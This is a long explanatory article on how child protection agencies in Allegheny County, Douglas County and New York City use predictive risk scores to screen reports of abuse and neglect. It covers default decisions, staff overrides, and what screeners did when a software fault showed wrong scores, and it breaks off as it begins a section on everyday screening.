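# Human oversight of algorithmic screening in child protection: staff checks, learning from errors, and recourse for families

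## How a report about a child is screened, and what the model adds

In algorithmic screening, a statistical model helps child protection staff decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. The model, called a predictive risk model, uses administrative records to estimate how likely a later event is, usually a child's removal from home. Staff receive the estimate as a risk score and make the decision themselves. In August 2016, the agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, became the first in the United States to screen reports this way, and researchers have studied it more closely than almost any other.

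Agencies call each report a referral, and one referral may concern several children. Staff either screen a referral in, which sends it for investigation, or screen it out, which closes it without one. American agencies received 4.365 million referrals in federal fiscal year 2024 and screened in 47.1 percent of them, according to the federal data in Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026). Staff closed the remaining 2.3 million or so at this stage. Agencies then identified 532,228 children as victims. Neglect accounts for 65.4 percent of them and physical abuse for 15.7 percent, according to *The Nation's Children* (2026), a fact sheet from the Child Welfare League of America.

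### From the hotline to the court

Suppose a teacher in Pittsburgh worries about a pupil who comes to school hungry and unwashed, and calls the state or county hotline. State hotline workers take down the details and forward them, while calls to the county line go directly to a call screener, who takes or reviews referrals and recommends whether to investigate. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) describes these steps.

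State staff sort referrals into two legal categories, according to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026) by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, two of whom helped build the county's model. Child Protective Services (CPS) referrals allege abuse as state law defines it, and the county must investigate every one. General Protective Services (GPS) referrals mostly allege neglect, and the county chooses which to investigate.

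The hungry pupil's referral would probably fall under GPS. The screener questions the caller and looks up the household in the county's Data Warehouse, which links child protection records with those of other public services. The screener then runs the model and recommends a course of action, which a supervisor reviews and approves. For the highest scores, the software recommends an investigation by default, but a supervisor can override it.

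If the county screens the referral in, the people who handle it next never see the score. An investigator from a regional office visits the home, talks to teachers and relatives, and may collect medical information. State law allows 60 days for the investigation. The agency then makes a formal finding, which is called a substantiation if it concludes that abuse or neglect took place. The investigator and a supervisor also decide whether to open a case, which they may do before the investigation ends. An open case can mean monitoring by a social worker, voluntary or mandatory services for the family, or the child's removal. Removal requires a court order, which a court will grant if there are imminent and unresolved concerns about the child's safety.

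So a screening score bears directly on one decision. It affects findings, services and removals only by changing which families an investigator visits.

The score also matters only for referrals that the law leaves to screeners' discretion. The county's software scores CPS referrals too, but statute already determines how those are handled. Of the 93,650 Allegheny referrals that Rittenhouse and colleagues analyzed, from January 2010 to September 2019, 85 percent were GPS, the discretionary kind, and screeners sent 44 percent of those to investigation. The discretionary cases were not clearly milder, since courts removed a child within three months after 5.4 percent of GPS referrals and 5.3 percent of CPS referrals. Among the GPS referrals that screeners chose to investigate, the rate was 9.2 percent. States define abuse and neglect differently, so a score may affect a larger or smaller share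 of referrals elsewhere.

### What the model adds

Allegheny's screeners could already consult the Data Warehouse before 2016. The county expected them to, but it gave them little guidance on how to weigh what they found and couldn't check whether they had looked. The records on a referral run to hundreds of data elements, as *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) points out, and a worker can hardly weigh them all systematically in each case. The model condenses facts that the screener could in principle have read, and it does so the same way every time. The county intended the score to help most where the caller's information is thin or inconclusive.

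Developers start with old referrals whose outcomes they can look up. For Allegheny, they collected calls from September 2008 to April 2016, then used those from April 2010 to April 2014 so that each had both a prior history and a follow-up period, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). Oregon's Department of Human Services, which modeled its tool on Allegheny's, used exactly 18 months of history and two years of follow-up for every referral. The department explained in a 2019 account of the tool that, without equal follow-up, a child reported last year would look safer than one reported five years ago because the first child has had less time to enter foster care.

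The developers next describe each referral by numbers, or features: how many earlier reports name the child, how long ago they came in, whether a parent has a jail record. Allegheny draws on child protection, court, jail and birth records and leaves race out. Oregon used more than 180 variables, all from its child welfare database. A fitting procedure then chooses the weights on these features that best reproduce what happened to past children. Allegheny moved in November 2018 to LASSO, a regression method that shrinks weights and sets many of them to zero. The result, for each child, is an estimate of

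P(court-ordered removal within two years | the child's features, referral screened in).

Developers can observe how often removal follows an investigation only in referrals that someone chose to investigate. Statisticians call this problem selective labels.

Before anyone uses the weights, developers test them on referrals they held back. Oregon made sure that the same child, or two children from one report, never appeared in both the training and test data, and that no feature contained information from after the call. Either mistake would have made the tool look more accurate than it was. Software then converts each probability into a score. Allegheny's runs from 1 (lowest risk) to 20 (highest), and Oregon's ran from 1 to 4. Allegheny's software scores every child in the alleged victim's home and gives the screener only the highest result. The score ranks referrals by predicted risk, so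 a 20 does not mean a 20 percent chance of removal.

Removal here is a proxy for what a screener wants to know, which is whether the child will come to harm. Developers choose a proxy largely for its frequency, because a model needs an outcome that occurs often enough to measure reliably, according to the *Predictive Risk Model FAQ*, an unsigned guide that favors these models. Deaths are too rare. CWLA counts 1,773 in 2024, or about one for every 2,500 referrals even if every child who died had been referred. The guide recommends checking a finished model against serious injuries and deaths, which is sound advice because removal is itself a decision by an agency and a court. A family may score high because children in its position are in danger or because agencies have been quick to remove such children, and removal records alone cannot show which.

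Most importantly, a score may leave out what the caller said. The inputs that Rittenhouse and colleagues list for Allegheny come from records. A model that uses only records gives two households with identical records the same score, even if one caller describes an untidy kitchen and the other a toddler alone in the street. Oregon's tool also used coded facts about the current report, such as the type of allegation and the source, but no text or voice. Brodsky (2026), in *Recognize*, a policy paper that supports the models, writes that many tools use details from the person reporting. Even then, the software has only what a worker has typed into a field. A score also can't reflect what never reached a public database, such as a grandmother who has moved in to help, a caller with a grudge, or a family that has always paid for private treatment. The screener may learn of these things by asking.

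### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a family that a model flags, or an agency investigates, unnecessarily. A false negative is a child at risk whom the model or the agency misses. A screener may keep a wrong score from leading to a wrong decision, but may also mistakenly override a correct score.

Needless investigations do harm. A stranger inspects the home and questions the child's teachers, and in Pennsylvania the investigation can last up to two months. Glaberson (2026), who directs research and advocacy at Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology, argues that agencies often order drug tests or parenting classes that have little to do with the original report, and that the strain sometimes causes parents to lose a job or a home. At worst, a child who was safe is taken from the family. A false negative leaves a child in danger, sometimes with fatal results, and leaves the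 parents without help that might have kept the family together.

Oregon cited its own record as a reason for building a tool. Within two years, 13 percent of the reports that staff assigned for investigation were followed by a removal, compared with 8 percent of those they did not assign. That is a small difference for such an important decision. But these figures do not measure how often staff were wrong, because a removal 20 months later may be unrelated to the original report, and an investigation that ends without removal may still have protected a child.

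Error rates are also easy to misread when the harm is rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 children will suffer serious harm, and that a model flags 1,000 children, including 60 of the 100. That is six times as many as a random pick of 1,000 would find, but 940 of the 1,000 flags, or 94 percent, are false alarms. The term "false positive rate" usually refers to a different share, the percentage of the 9,900 unharmed children whom the model flags, which here is 9.5 percent. Los Angeles County dropped an early model in 2017 that had an apparent false positive rate of 95 percent, according to *Los Angeles County quietly drops its first child welfare predictive analytics experiment* (2017) by NCCPR, a campaign group opposed to such models. That figure would be fairly ordinary as the share of flags that were false alarms, but damning as the share of unharmed children who were flagged.

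Lowering the cutoff for a flag would catch more of the 40 children whom the model missed, but it would also flag more of the 9,900. With a fixed model and no other information, an agency can reduce one type of error only by increasing the other. A screener who uses information from the call might reduce both, but only by departing from the score in the right cases.

Two habits can keep screeners from using the score well. Automation bias is following a machine's recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. For example, a caller might describe a small child whose parents leave her alone overnight, but the screener closes the referral because the score is low. Algorithm aversion is disregarding a machine's recommendation even where it is useful. A screener might get a vague call about a family whose score is high because of many earlier reports, and ignore the score in the belief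 that computers do not understand families. Either habit can lead a screener to miss a child in danger, as in these examples, or to send an investigator to a family without need, by deferring to a mistaken high score or dismissing a correct low one.

### Where adoption stands in 2026

Most American agencies still rely on professional judgment and manual risk assessments with fixed questions and weights. The federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF) wants that to change. In March 2026 it argued, in *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*, that manual tools are slow, prone to human error and barely predictive, and that predictive risk models are more accurate and consistent for far less work. On May 28 ACF (2026) offered $6 million for pilots. In August it chose eight states, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards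 $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. Each receives roughly $600,000 for a three-year project with a planned start of September 30. Only some of the projects concern hotline calls; others deal with foster placements or paperwork. ACF's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) requires recipients to monitor their models over time and plan how they will set risk thresholds and give staff opportunities to override them.

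Few agencies use these models. Brodsky lists Northampton County in Pennsylvania, several Colorado counties and, most recently, Idaho, which uses a model statewide. Los Angeles County and New York City apply theirs to investigations under way, so findings about hotline screening may not apply to them. Los Angeles County began piloting its tool in 2021 after giving up an earlier one. The tool directs supervisors' attention, according to Los Angeles County DCFS's *Risk Stratification One Year Update* (2022).

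Some states have abandoned screening tools or plans for them. California dropped a statewide proposal in 2019 after examining its possible effects on racial equity, and Illinois dropped a tool as well, according to WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*, an Associated Press article from 2022. Oregon retired its model in June 2022 and told staff that the change would reduce disparities in who faces investigation, though a spokesman would not elaborate (Ho and Burke, *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*, 2022). Its hotline moved to Structured Decision Making, a commercial system of structured questionnaires. The manual is Oregon DHS's *SDM Screening and Response Time Assessment* (2024).

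Supporters compare the models with what agencies do now, so in their view a model needs only to sort referrals better than a hurried person with a checklist. Erin Dalton, who directs Allegheny County's Department of Human Services, told the Associated Press that workers should not have to make 14,000 to 16,000 such decisions a year on "incredibly imperfect information." Brodsky adds that the warning signs before a child's death are often scattered across old reports, none of them alarming alone.

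Critics object to the records the models use, because public databases hold far more about poor families than about rich ones. Oregon DHS conceded that leaving race out of a model does not remove its influence, since the number of past reports can act as a proxy for it. Glaberson argues that Allegheny's model may predict "the risk posed by the system itself," the chance that officials will keep watching a family or separate it, and that the software lets responsibility shift to low-level staff. She also asks whether the money would do more good if spent on housing or child care. Proof that a model outperforms a checklist would answer the supporters' question but not hers.

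## Where staff can disagree with a score

Agencies that use predictive risk models usually stress that a person makes the decision. How free that person is to disagree with the score depends on workflow details such as whether staff form a view before they see it and how much work it takes to go against it. Allegheny County, Douglas County in Colorado and New York City have each set up these details differently.

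### Allegheny County: a default that a supervisor can override

Before August 2016, Allegheny's call screeners collected information and supervisors made the decisions. Since the county introduced the model, screeners have made a recommendation for the supervisor to review, according to Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation that the county commissioned. Screeners now also rate the level of risk and the severity of any threat to the child's safety before they run the model.

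The software locks the two ratings once the screener has viewed the score. One screener wanted the county to remove the lock so that staff could adjust the ratings later. But the lock preserves a judgment that the score cannot have influenced, which a supervisor can compare with the score.

Staff must generate a score before they finalize a decision, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). When the Data Warehouse holds nothing beyond basic demographic details on anyone involved, the software produces no score and staff decide without one. This happened with about 10 percent of referrals in April 2017.

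The first version of the tool ran two models. One predicted removal if the county investigated, and the other predicted a new referral if it did not. The screener saw only the highest score that either model gave any child. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), the developers' own account, gives the example of two children. One scores 12 for removal and 15 for a new referral, the other scores 7 and 11, and the screener sees a 15.

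If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the software marked the referral as a "mandatory" screen-in. The county chose that cutoff to capture as many children at heightened risk of fatal or near-fatal abuse as possible. The label was misleading because a supervisor could still close the referral. The county documented and reviewed these overrides. Staff screened in 61 percent of the marked referrals between December 2016 and November 2018, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

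The county replaced this version on November 29, 2018. It dropped the second model, partly because a custody dispute with frequent calls could produce a high score. It also added the allegations themselves to the inputs, so the score depended partly on what the caller reported. The biggest change for staff was that labels replaced the numbers at the two ends of the scale. Referrals labeled "high-risk protocol" are investigated by default, and those labeled "low-risk protocol" are closed by default. Vaithianathan and colleagues call these defaults "nudges." A supervisor who wants to close a high-risk referral has to override the default and justify the decision in writing.

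The county has changed the conditions over time:

| Period | Default to investigate | Default to close |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 to November 2018 | Removal score of 18 or more | None |
| November 2018 to October 2019 | Score of 18 or more, and a child aged 16 or under | Score of 10 or less, and every child aged 12 or over |
| Since October 26, 2019 | Score of 18 or more, and a child under 16 | Score of 12 or less, and every child aged 7 or over |

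The Allegheny County Department of Human Services published the current conditions in April 2024. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) gives the first age limit as 16 or under, so it is unclear how the software treats a household whose youngest child is 16. All other referrals show a number from 1 to 20 and have no default.

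If the hungry pupil from Pittsburgh were nine, had no siblings and scored 11, a screener in early 2019 would have seen the number with no recommendation attached. Today the screener would see "low-risk protocol" and the software would enter a decision to close, so a supervisor would have to step in to send an investigator. If he had a four-year-old sister and the score were still 11, the software would not enter a default decision, because one child in the home would be under seven.

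The software now enters a default decision for roughly a third of the children in discretionary referrals. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that in the year after October 2019, 25 percent of children in these referrals fell under the high-risk protocol and 9 percent under the low-risk protocol. Staff overrode the default for 18 percent of the high-risk group and 19 percent of the low-risk group. Under the first version of the software, they had closed 39 percent of the referrals marked mandatory. The stronger default probably explains some of the fall from 39 to 18 percent, but not necessarily all of it. Since July 2019 the county has sent most new referrals about families with open cases to a full investigation, which raises the screen-in rate for high scores whatever the software recommends. The pandemic also began partway through the year studied.

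Staff cannot change a score, but they can use a feedback function to report one that looks wrong. In April 2024 Allegheny County still listed giving screeners feedback on their overrides as a future task. The public web page of its Department of Human Services, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as supporting professional judgment and does not mention the defaults.

### Douglas County: discussion first and no default

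In Douglas County, south of Denver, a team of caseworkers decides together on each referral. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of these meetings from soon after the county introduced its tool. The team first reviews the family's earlier contacts with child protection and the parents' criminal justice records, then reads the new report, discusses it and reaches a provisional view. It opens the score only after that, and is supposed to weigh it in the final decision. Teams spent about 12 minutes on the average referral. In a randomized trial, the county showed scores to some teams and withheld them from others.

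The screen shows a score from 1 to 20 on a dial. Beside it, a chart gives the share of children at each score whom the model expects to enter out-of-home care within two years. At the time, that share was below 5 percent for scores under 9 and 35 percent for a score of 20. A team can therefore see that the model expects most children with even the highest score not to enter care in that period.

No score obliges the team to do anything, and Eiermann and colleagues don't describe any form the team must complete or approval it must seek when it disagrees with one. But a supervisor may review the decision later, so staff can still feel some pressure to follow the score. In one meeting, caseworkers worried that a supervisor would overturn their decision to close a referral "because of the score."

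The county told caseworkers in a three-hour training session that the score did not account for the current report. The model used 460 predictors that the developers drew from child protection and public benefits records in the rest of the Denver area. It did not use the parents' criminal justice records, although the team had them. The software ran once a day at the close of business, so some referrals that arrived after 5 p.m. never received a score. The county has since updated the tool, and the teams moved to virtual meetings during the pandemic.

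### New York City: a score that caseworkers do not see

New York's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) uses its main model after an investigation has begun. ACS must investigate the reports it receives, about 60,000 a year according to *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* (Washington, 2025), which draws on interviews with parents and more than 1,300 pages of public records. ACS has enough staff to give only 200 or 300 cases a month, or about one investigation in 20, an extra internal review, which it calls quality assurance.

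Since 2018, New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) has used a model to choose which cases get further review. ACS built the model from cases in 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child, and it uses 279 variables, according to The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse*. Cases that score above a cutoff go to a more senior specialist, who may call an "action meeting" with the investigators. The specialist can direct them to take steps they might otherwise have skipped, such as interviewing relatives, referring the family to services or consulting the agency's lawyers.

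The Markup reported that ACS does not tell caseworkers, families or families' lawyers when the model has flagged a case. The city's disclosures do not settle whether this is so. City law requires agencies to list their automated tools each year, but the entries do not explain in detail how caseworkers use ACS's algorithms, which numbered six by 2026, according to Defector. In 2023 the state comptroller reported only that ACS used the model to prioritize cases for quality assurance, as VICE noted. A caseworker whom a specialist calls to an action meeting may still guess that the model flagged the case.

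Scores may be more visible elsewhere in the agency. Washington found that ACS also uses scores to decide how closely to monitor a family during an investigation, and to classify families as high or low risk when they are due to leave preventive services, such as counseling. Staff who handle a family's exit presumably see that classification.

ACS argues that its algorithms need no public oversight because they only prioritize cases for employees to review. A spokesperson, Marisa Kaufman, told The Markup that staff decide on interventions and a machine never does so directly. This reasonably addresses the fear that software removes children from their homes, but it is a weaker argument against oversight because the choice of cases also affects families. Staff may question a flagged family's relatives and teachers again, while a family below the cutoff misses a second review that might have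 protected a child.

ACS's internal audit found that the model identified past cases that ended in harm better than the agency's earlier criteria, such as a child under one or a caretaker's drug use. ACS also acknowledged in the audit that the predictions "are more likely to be incorrect than correct," because severe harm is rare. ACS has not studied whether the extra review changes what happens to a family, and Kaufman said such an experiment was not feasible, so neither the agency nor its critics can say how much a flag affects families.

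### Should the software enter a decision?

Supporters of defaults can point to the decisions staff made without them. Before 2016, Allegheny's screeners closed one in four of the referrals that the model would have ranked highest, and investigated 48 percent of those it would have ranked lowest. Only 1 percent of those low-risk investigations led to a removal within two years. The developers think that screeners, short of time, relied heavily on the allegation. These figures judge the staff by removal, the model's proxy outcome, so they favor the model somewhat. Even so, investigating nearly half of the lowest-ranked referrals is hard to defend.

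Showing staff a score may not be enough to change this. In Hornby Zeller's follow-up survey, some Allegheny screeners said they did not use the score because they had settled on a recommendation before running it. A default makes it harder to ignore the records in this way. It also gives two supervisors with similar referrals the same starting point, and the agency can later check the written justification against what happened to the child.

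The main argument against defaults is that they pressure staff to comply. The county's 2024 review acknowledges that some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. A supervisor must write an explanation to close a high-risk referral but not to accept the default to investigate. If the child is later hurt, the file shows who closed the referral and why, but a needless investigation may leave no comparable explanation to examine. A cautious supervisor therefore has reason to accept a default to investigate even when the score looks wrong, while a default to close may push a tired supervisor toward closing the referral.

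In 2019, the county answered the question of whether staff would be afraid to "defy the score" by saying that supervisors had full discretion and had screened in just 63 percent of "mandatory" referrals in the tool's first full year. This showed that staff could disagree, at least under the first version, but not that they disagreed in the right cases. The later, higher rate of agreement is also ambiguous, because staff may go along with a default either because it has persuaded them or because objecting is a nuisance. Evidence about outcomes is needed to tell whether mandatory thresholds lead to better decisions.

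### What a frontline worker can catch

Allegheny's screeners are well placed to notice what the records lack because they hear from the caller and look at the files before the score appears. This independent review mattered when a malfunction produced wrong scores. But a screener must persuade a supervisor to override a default. When a protocol applies, the screener does not see the number, so a 1 and a 12 look the same. When a number does appear, it is only the household's highest score, so the screener cannot tell which child the score belongs to.

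A Douglas County team can draw on several people's knowledge of families and local services. In one case, caseworkers thought a score was too high because it reflected old allegations against a biological parent with whom the child did not stay overnight, while the report concerned a stepparent. But they could only guess at the reason for the score, because the screen didn't show the factors behind it. Without a written reason for each disagreement, the county would also find it hard to learn later which disagreements were sound.

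New York's caseworkers visit the home without knowing the score, so it cannot influence what they notice there. But they also cannot point out that a flag rests on an outdated record or on a sibling who has moved away. A specialist may catch an interview that the caseworker forgot, but only in a case the model has flagged. If a dangerous case scores low, the caseworker does not know that it went unflagged, and so has no particular reason to ask for a second opinion.

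## What staff did when the scores were wrong

For more than two years after August 2016, a fault in Allegheny County's software often gave screeners the wrong score. The county later recalculated the scores, so researchers could compare the scores staff had seen with those the model should have produced, and look at what staff had decided. It would have been unethical to give staff wrong scores about real children deliberately for a study.

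Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used the accident to study whether screeners can recognize a wrong score and depart from it. They published their first findings in 2020 in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. A longer 2022 version adds regression models and states one of the main results more cautiously.

### How the scores went wrong

The first version of the model was a logistic regression, which adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a probability. When a screener asked for a score, the software queried the county's databases for the features, and some queries wrongly returned 0. A child with four earlier reports could be scored as having none. The reason, as the Allegheny County Department of Human Services explained in 2019, is probably that programmers had pointed some queries at the tables for finished records, but the data for a call that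 staff are still screening are in temporary tables.

Suppose each earlier report adds 0.2 to the total. For the child with four reports, a false zero removes 0.8, which cuts the estimated odds of removal by more than half (e^−0.8 is about 0.45). A false zero can also raise a score, because some features lower it. The county estimated that receiving public benefits lowered the score for 45 percent of families, so a benefit that the query missed could make a family look riskier than it was.

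The scores also differ because people's roles in a case can change after the call, for instance when staff identify a different adult as the alleged perpetrator. The recalculated score reflects the later records. De-Arteaga and her co-authors think this had much less effect than the false zeros.

The errors were common but often small. Counts in the 2022 version, which covers 10,946 referrals up to December 2017, imply that the score shown on screen was too low in 53 percent of referrals, too high in 24 percent and right in 22 percent. The fault had a larger effect on the "mandatory" label. Of the 2,849 referrals that should have carried the label, 1,958 (69 percent) did not. Only 41 referrals carried it by mistake.

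Screeners did not know about the fault, but they noticed odd scores. In a survey during the tool's first seven months, nearly three-quarters said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11 percent said they frequently did. They told a supervisor, checked the data themselves or contacted technical staff. Yet the fault lasted until February 2019 (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*). The county has since acknowledged that its early quality checks were too weak. The software did not warn analysts about unusual input values, and it saved so few intermediate steps that tracing a single error took a long time. Staff could therefore question individual scores without anyone realizing that the same fault affected thousands of families.

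### The test

The 2020 version covers referrals from August 2016 to December 2017 and excludes three groups. In 7.5 percent of referrals, the software had shown no score. In another 19 percent, state law required an investigation. Of the rest, 19 percent concerned families with an open investigation, for whom screeners make no decision. This left 11,802 referrals, about three in five, in which staff had a score and could choose whether to investigate.

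If staff followed only the displayed score, they would investigate referrals with the same displayed score equally often, whether that score was right or wrong. If, among these referrals, they investigated more often when the recalculated score was higher, something other than the displayed score must have influenced them.

Researchers call it an error of omission when staff close a referral because its score was too low, and an error of commission when they investigate a family because its score was too high.

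### Scores that were too low

Staff largely made up for scores that were too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of the referrals that should have scored higher and around 30 percent of the others. They investigated about 30 percent of even the referrals with the lowest displayed scores.

Suppose the hungry pupil's teacher had called in the spring of 2017. Four earlier reports name the boy, and his mother has a jail record, but the queries return zeros for both. The screen shows a 13 and no label, when the right inputs would have produced an 18 and a "mandatory" label. By the time the score appears, the screener has already listened to the teacher, read the four reports in the Data Warehouse and rated the risk as high. She recommends an investigation and the supervisor agrees. They can make this decision without realizing that the 13 is wrong, as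 long as they give more weight to the reports than to the number.

Staff investigated referrals that should have carried the label at about the same rate whether the label appeared or was missing, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

Investigators never saw the scores, so their decisions offer a partial check on whether these extra investigations were worthwhile. Of the referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15 that staff sent for investigation, investigators accepted for services more than half of those whose scores were mistakenly low, compared with 15 percent of the others. This is fairly good evidence that the screeners had picked out families with greater needs. It doesn't prove that the children were in danger, because investigators could read the same family history as the screeners and may have reacted to it in the same way.

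### Scores that were too high

Staff did much less to correct scores that were too high. In most score bands, they investigated these referrals about as often as correctly scored ones. The only exception was the top band, where they investigated 66 percent of all referrals labeled "mandatory" but 57 percent of those labeled that way by mistake.

Those two percentages are the study's best-known result, and they come from very few families. The 2022 version, which selects referrals slightly differently, has only 41 mistaken labels. If the 2020 data had about as many, 57 percent would be 23 families and 66 percent would be 27, and a difference of four families could easily be due to chance.

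The longer analysis also makes a more useful comparison, between mistakenly labeled referrals and other referrals that did not qualify for a label. Staff investigated the mistakenly labeled families more often, and those investigations were less likely to lead to services. Neither difference met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance, but both point toward automation bias. Staff may have been slightly less likely to follow a wrong label than a correct one, and still have investigated some families because of a wrong label.

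For ordinary scores without a label, the 2022 analysis found little sign that staff had investigated families needlessly. Staff were slightly more likely to investigate when the score was too high, but those cases led to services about as often as comparable investigations did.

Cheng and Chouldechova suggest three reasons why staff catch scores that are too low more easily than scores that are too high. A score that is too high may be harder to recognize, people tend to move toward a machine's advice, and staff may worry more about missing a child in danger than about making a needless visit. The records probably matter too. When a false zero lowers a score, the screener can find and read the old report that the score missed, but when a score is too high, no single entry contradicts it. The screener would have to sense that the whole file does not justify a 17, and the software does not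 show which features produced the number.

Families bear the consequences when nobody corrects a score that is too high. In the middle score bands, a family whose score was wrongly inflated to 14 faced roughly the same chance of an investigation as a family whose score of 14 was correct.

### Did staff really correct the errors?

The recalculated score uses better inputs, but it still predicts removals and new reports rather than harm. A screener who closed a referral with a recalculated score of 18 was therefore not necessarily wrong.

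*Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compares the decisions staff made with those the corrected scores alone would have produced, judging both by the events the model predicts. In the first analysis, the scores alone were accurate for 51.0 percent of children, and staff with the tool for 46.5 percent. The county then sent a newer dataset and recommended other rules for excluding referrals, which changed the results to 48.4 percent for the scores and 50.4 percent for staff. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not say which was more accurate. It would therefore be a mistake to treat every departure from the corrected score as an error, or every move toward it as a success.

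A second difficulty is that the errors were not random. A false zero changes nothing for a family whose true value is zero, so the fault mainly lowered the scores of families with long records. De-Arteaga and her co-authors found that they could partly predict the size of the error from the other data on a referral. They also compared families with the same recalculated score, month, screener and type of allegation, and found that the odds of investigation were about 70 percent higher when the displayed score was too low than when it was correct. If staff had only been correcting the errors, they should have investigated both groups at similar rates. The families whose displayed scores were too low were probably in more trouble than even the correct score would have indicated, and staff would have investigated many of them because of the call alone.

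Cheng and Chouldechova found that, at the same displayed score, staff investigated referrals whose scores were too low 27 percentage points more often than referrals whose scores were correct. The gap fell to 12 points after the researchers accounted for the allegations, the people involved, the supervisor and the time of year. The allegations are part of what a good screener uses to catch a wrong score, so the 12-point gap may understate how well staff did this. But the 27-point gap includes families that nobody would have overlooked.

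Researchers cannot check how staff treated the same kinds of families before the tool existed, which would be the ideal comparison. Neither they nor the county have been able to reproduce the fault, so nobody knows what false scores the software would have given to earlier referrals.

Staff may also have been ignoring the scores rather than correcting them, since a screener who never looked at the number would still investigate families with long records whose scores were too low. But staff behavior changed when the tool arrived. Staff investigated 65 percent of referrals that qualified for the "mandatory" label before August 2016 and 77 percent afterward, while the share of other referrals they investigated fell from 61 to 49 percent. The label cannot account for the whole rise, since it was missing from more than two-thirds of the referrals that qualified. Most of these unlabeled referrals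 still showed fairly high scores, and De-Arteaga and her co-authors suggest that the tool may also have made staff pay more attention to a family's history in general. So the tool could have influenced a screener who disregarded a particular score.

Staff also worked under favorable conditions. The fault corrupted the inputs to the score but not the records, so screeners could still read the correct history. Many had learned the job before the tool existed and were used to interpreting the raw data. The same fault could lead to much worse results at an agency whose staff see only the score.

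It is less clear whether an explanation beside each score would have helped. A line reading "earlier reports: 0" might have exposed the fault within days, because a screener with four reports open would have seen the mismatch. Staff might instead have trusted the summary and stopped opening the reports. The researchers raise both possibilities but have no data to decide between them.

### Experienced and newer screeners

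If prior training kept staff from being misled by the false scores, that protection would fade as the trained staff left. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this with referrals from December 2016 to December 2019, dividing 76 screeners into three groups. Eleven senior screeners had each handled at least 300 referrals before the tool was introduced and at least 300 after. Sixteen junior screeners had started after the tool was introduced and had each handled at least 300. The other 49, mostly temporary staff the county brings in to help with the workload, handled a quarter of the referrals.

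Junior screeners followed the score more closely than senior screeners. For otherwise similar referrals, a displayed score of 20 rather than 1 raised the chance of an investigation by about 15 percentage points when a senior screener took the call, and by about 21 points when a junior screener did. Temporary staff did not differ significantly from senior staff in how closely they followed the score. Senior screeners also investigated more families overall than junior screeners. At a score of 13, which is close to the average, the difference works out to about six points.

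Experience may not fully explain these gaps, because supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave senior screeners more complex cases. The three groups had nearly the same average scores, so any difference in complexity would have to come from things the scores do not capture, such as how worried a caller sounded.

Experience made no measurable difference to how staff dealt with wrong scores. When a referral without a "mandatory" label had a score that was too low, all three experience groups were more likely to investigate, by about 14 or 15 percentage points. No group noticeably corrected for scores that were too high. Among referrals with the label, those handled by senior screeners were about five points less likely to be investigated when the score was too high, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

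This partly answers the worry about prior training, since screeners who had never worked without the tool corrected for low scores as well as their more experienced colleagues did. But the study records the final decision, which a supervisor approves, so a supervisor may have caught what a newer screener missed. The newer screeners could also get advice from colleagues who had done the job without the tool.

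Cheng and Chouldechova also used the faulty scores to examine a racial gap in investigations. At the same displayed score, staff investigated referrals involving Black children 3.5 percentage points more often than those involving white children. But scores for white children were more likely to be too high. When the researchers allowed for whether each score was too high or too low, the gap almost disappeared. They caution that this does not show that race has no influence on who faces an investigation, because records can carry the effects of past discrimination.

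### What happens as staff turn over

Child protection agencies lose staff quickly. In Allegheny County, 76 people took calls over about three years, though the county had only 23 screener positions in April 2019. Cheng and Chouldechova advise agencies with high turnover to find ways to preserve what experienced staff know, and to teach new staff both what the score is meant to predict and what it leaves out. This seems sensible. Newer staff coped well with the false scores, but they gave each point of the score more weight, so their decisions will move further when a score is wrong and nobody notices. The 11 senior screeners in Allegheny could still show others how to read a file without a score, but ten years after an agency adopts a model, it is likely to have few people left who remember working without one.

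The software has also changed. All the comparisons between displayed and recalculated scores come from before August 2018, when the software did not yet close any referrals by default. If the teacher's call came in today and false zeros lowered the pupil's score to 9, a screener who had read the old reports would also have to override that default. These comparisons don't show how often staff would do so.

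## How staff use scores in everyday screening

During Allegheny's software fault, researchers could compare the score on the screen with a corrected one. In everyday screening, the software works as its developers intended, so researchers have no corrected score for comparison, and nobody at the hotline knows whether a score of 17 is a good guide to a particular child's risk. Allegheny County DHS (2024) says screeners may use the score "as part of a holistic consideration of risk," which leaves them to decide how much weight to give it.

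### Which scores get attention

The most direct evidence on these decisions comes from Douglas County, where researchers filmed 52 team meetings and got usable recordings of 41. Eiermann and colleagues analyzed transcripts covering 207 referrals. These record what caseworkers said to each other while deciding, which is better evidence than what people later recall in interviews.

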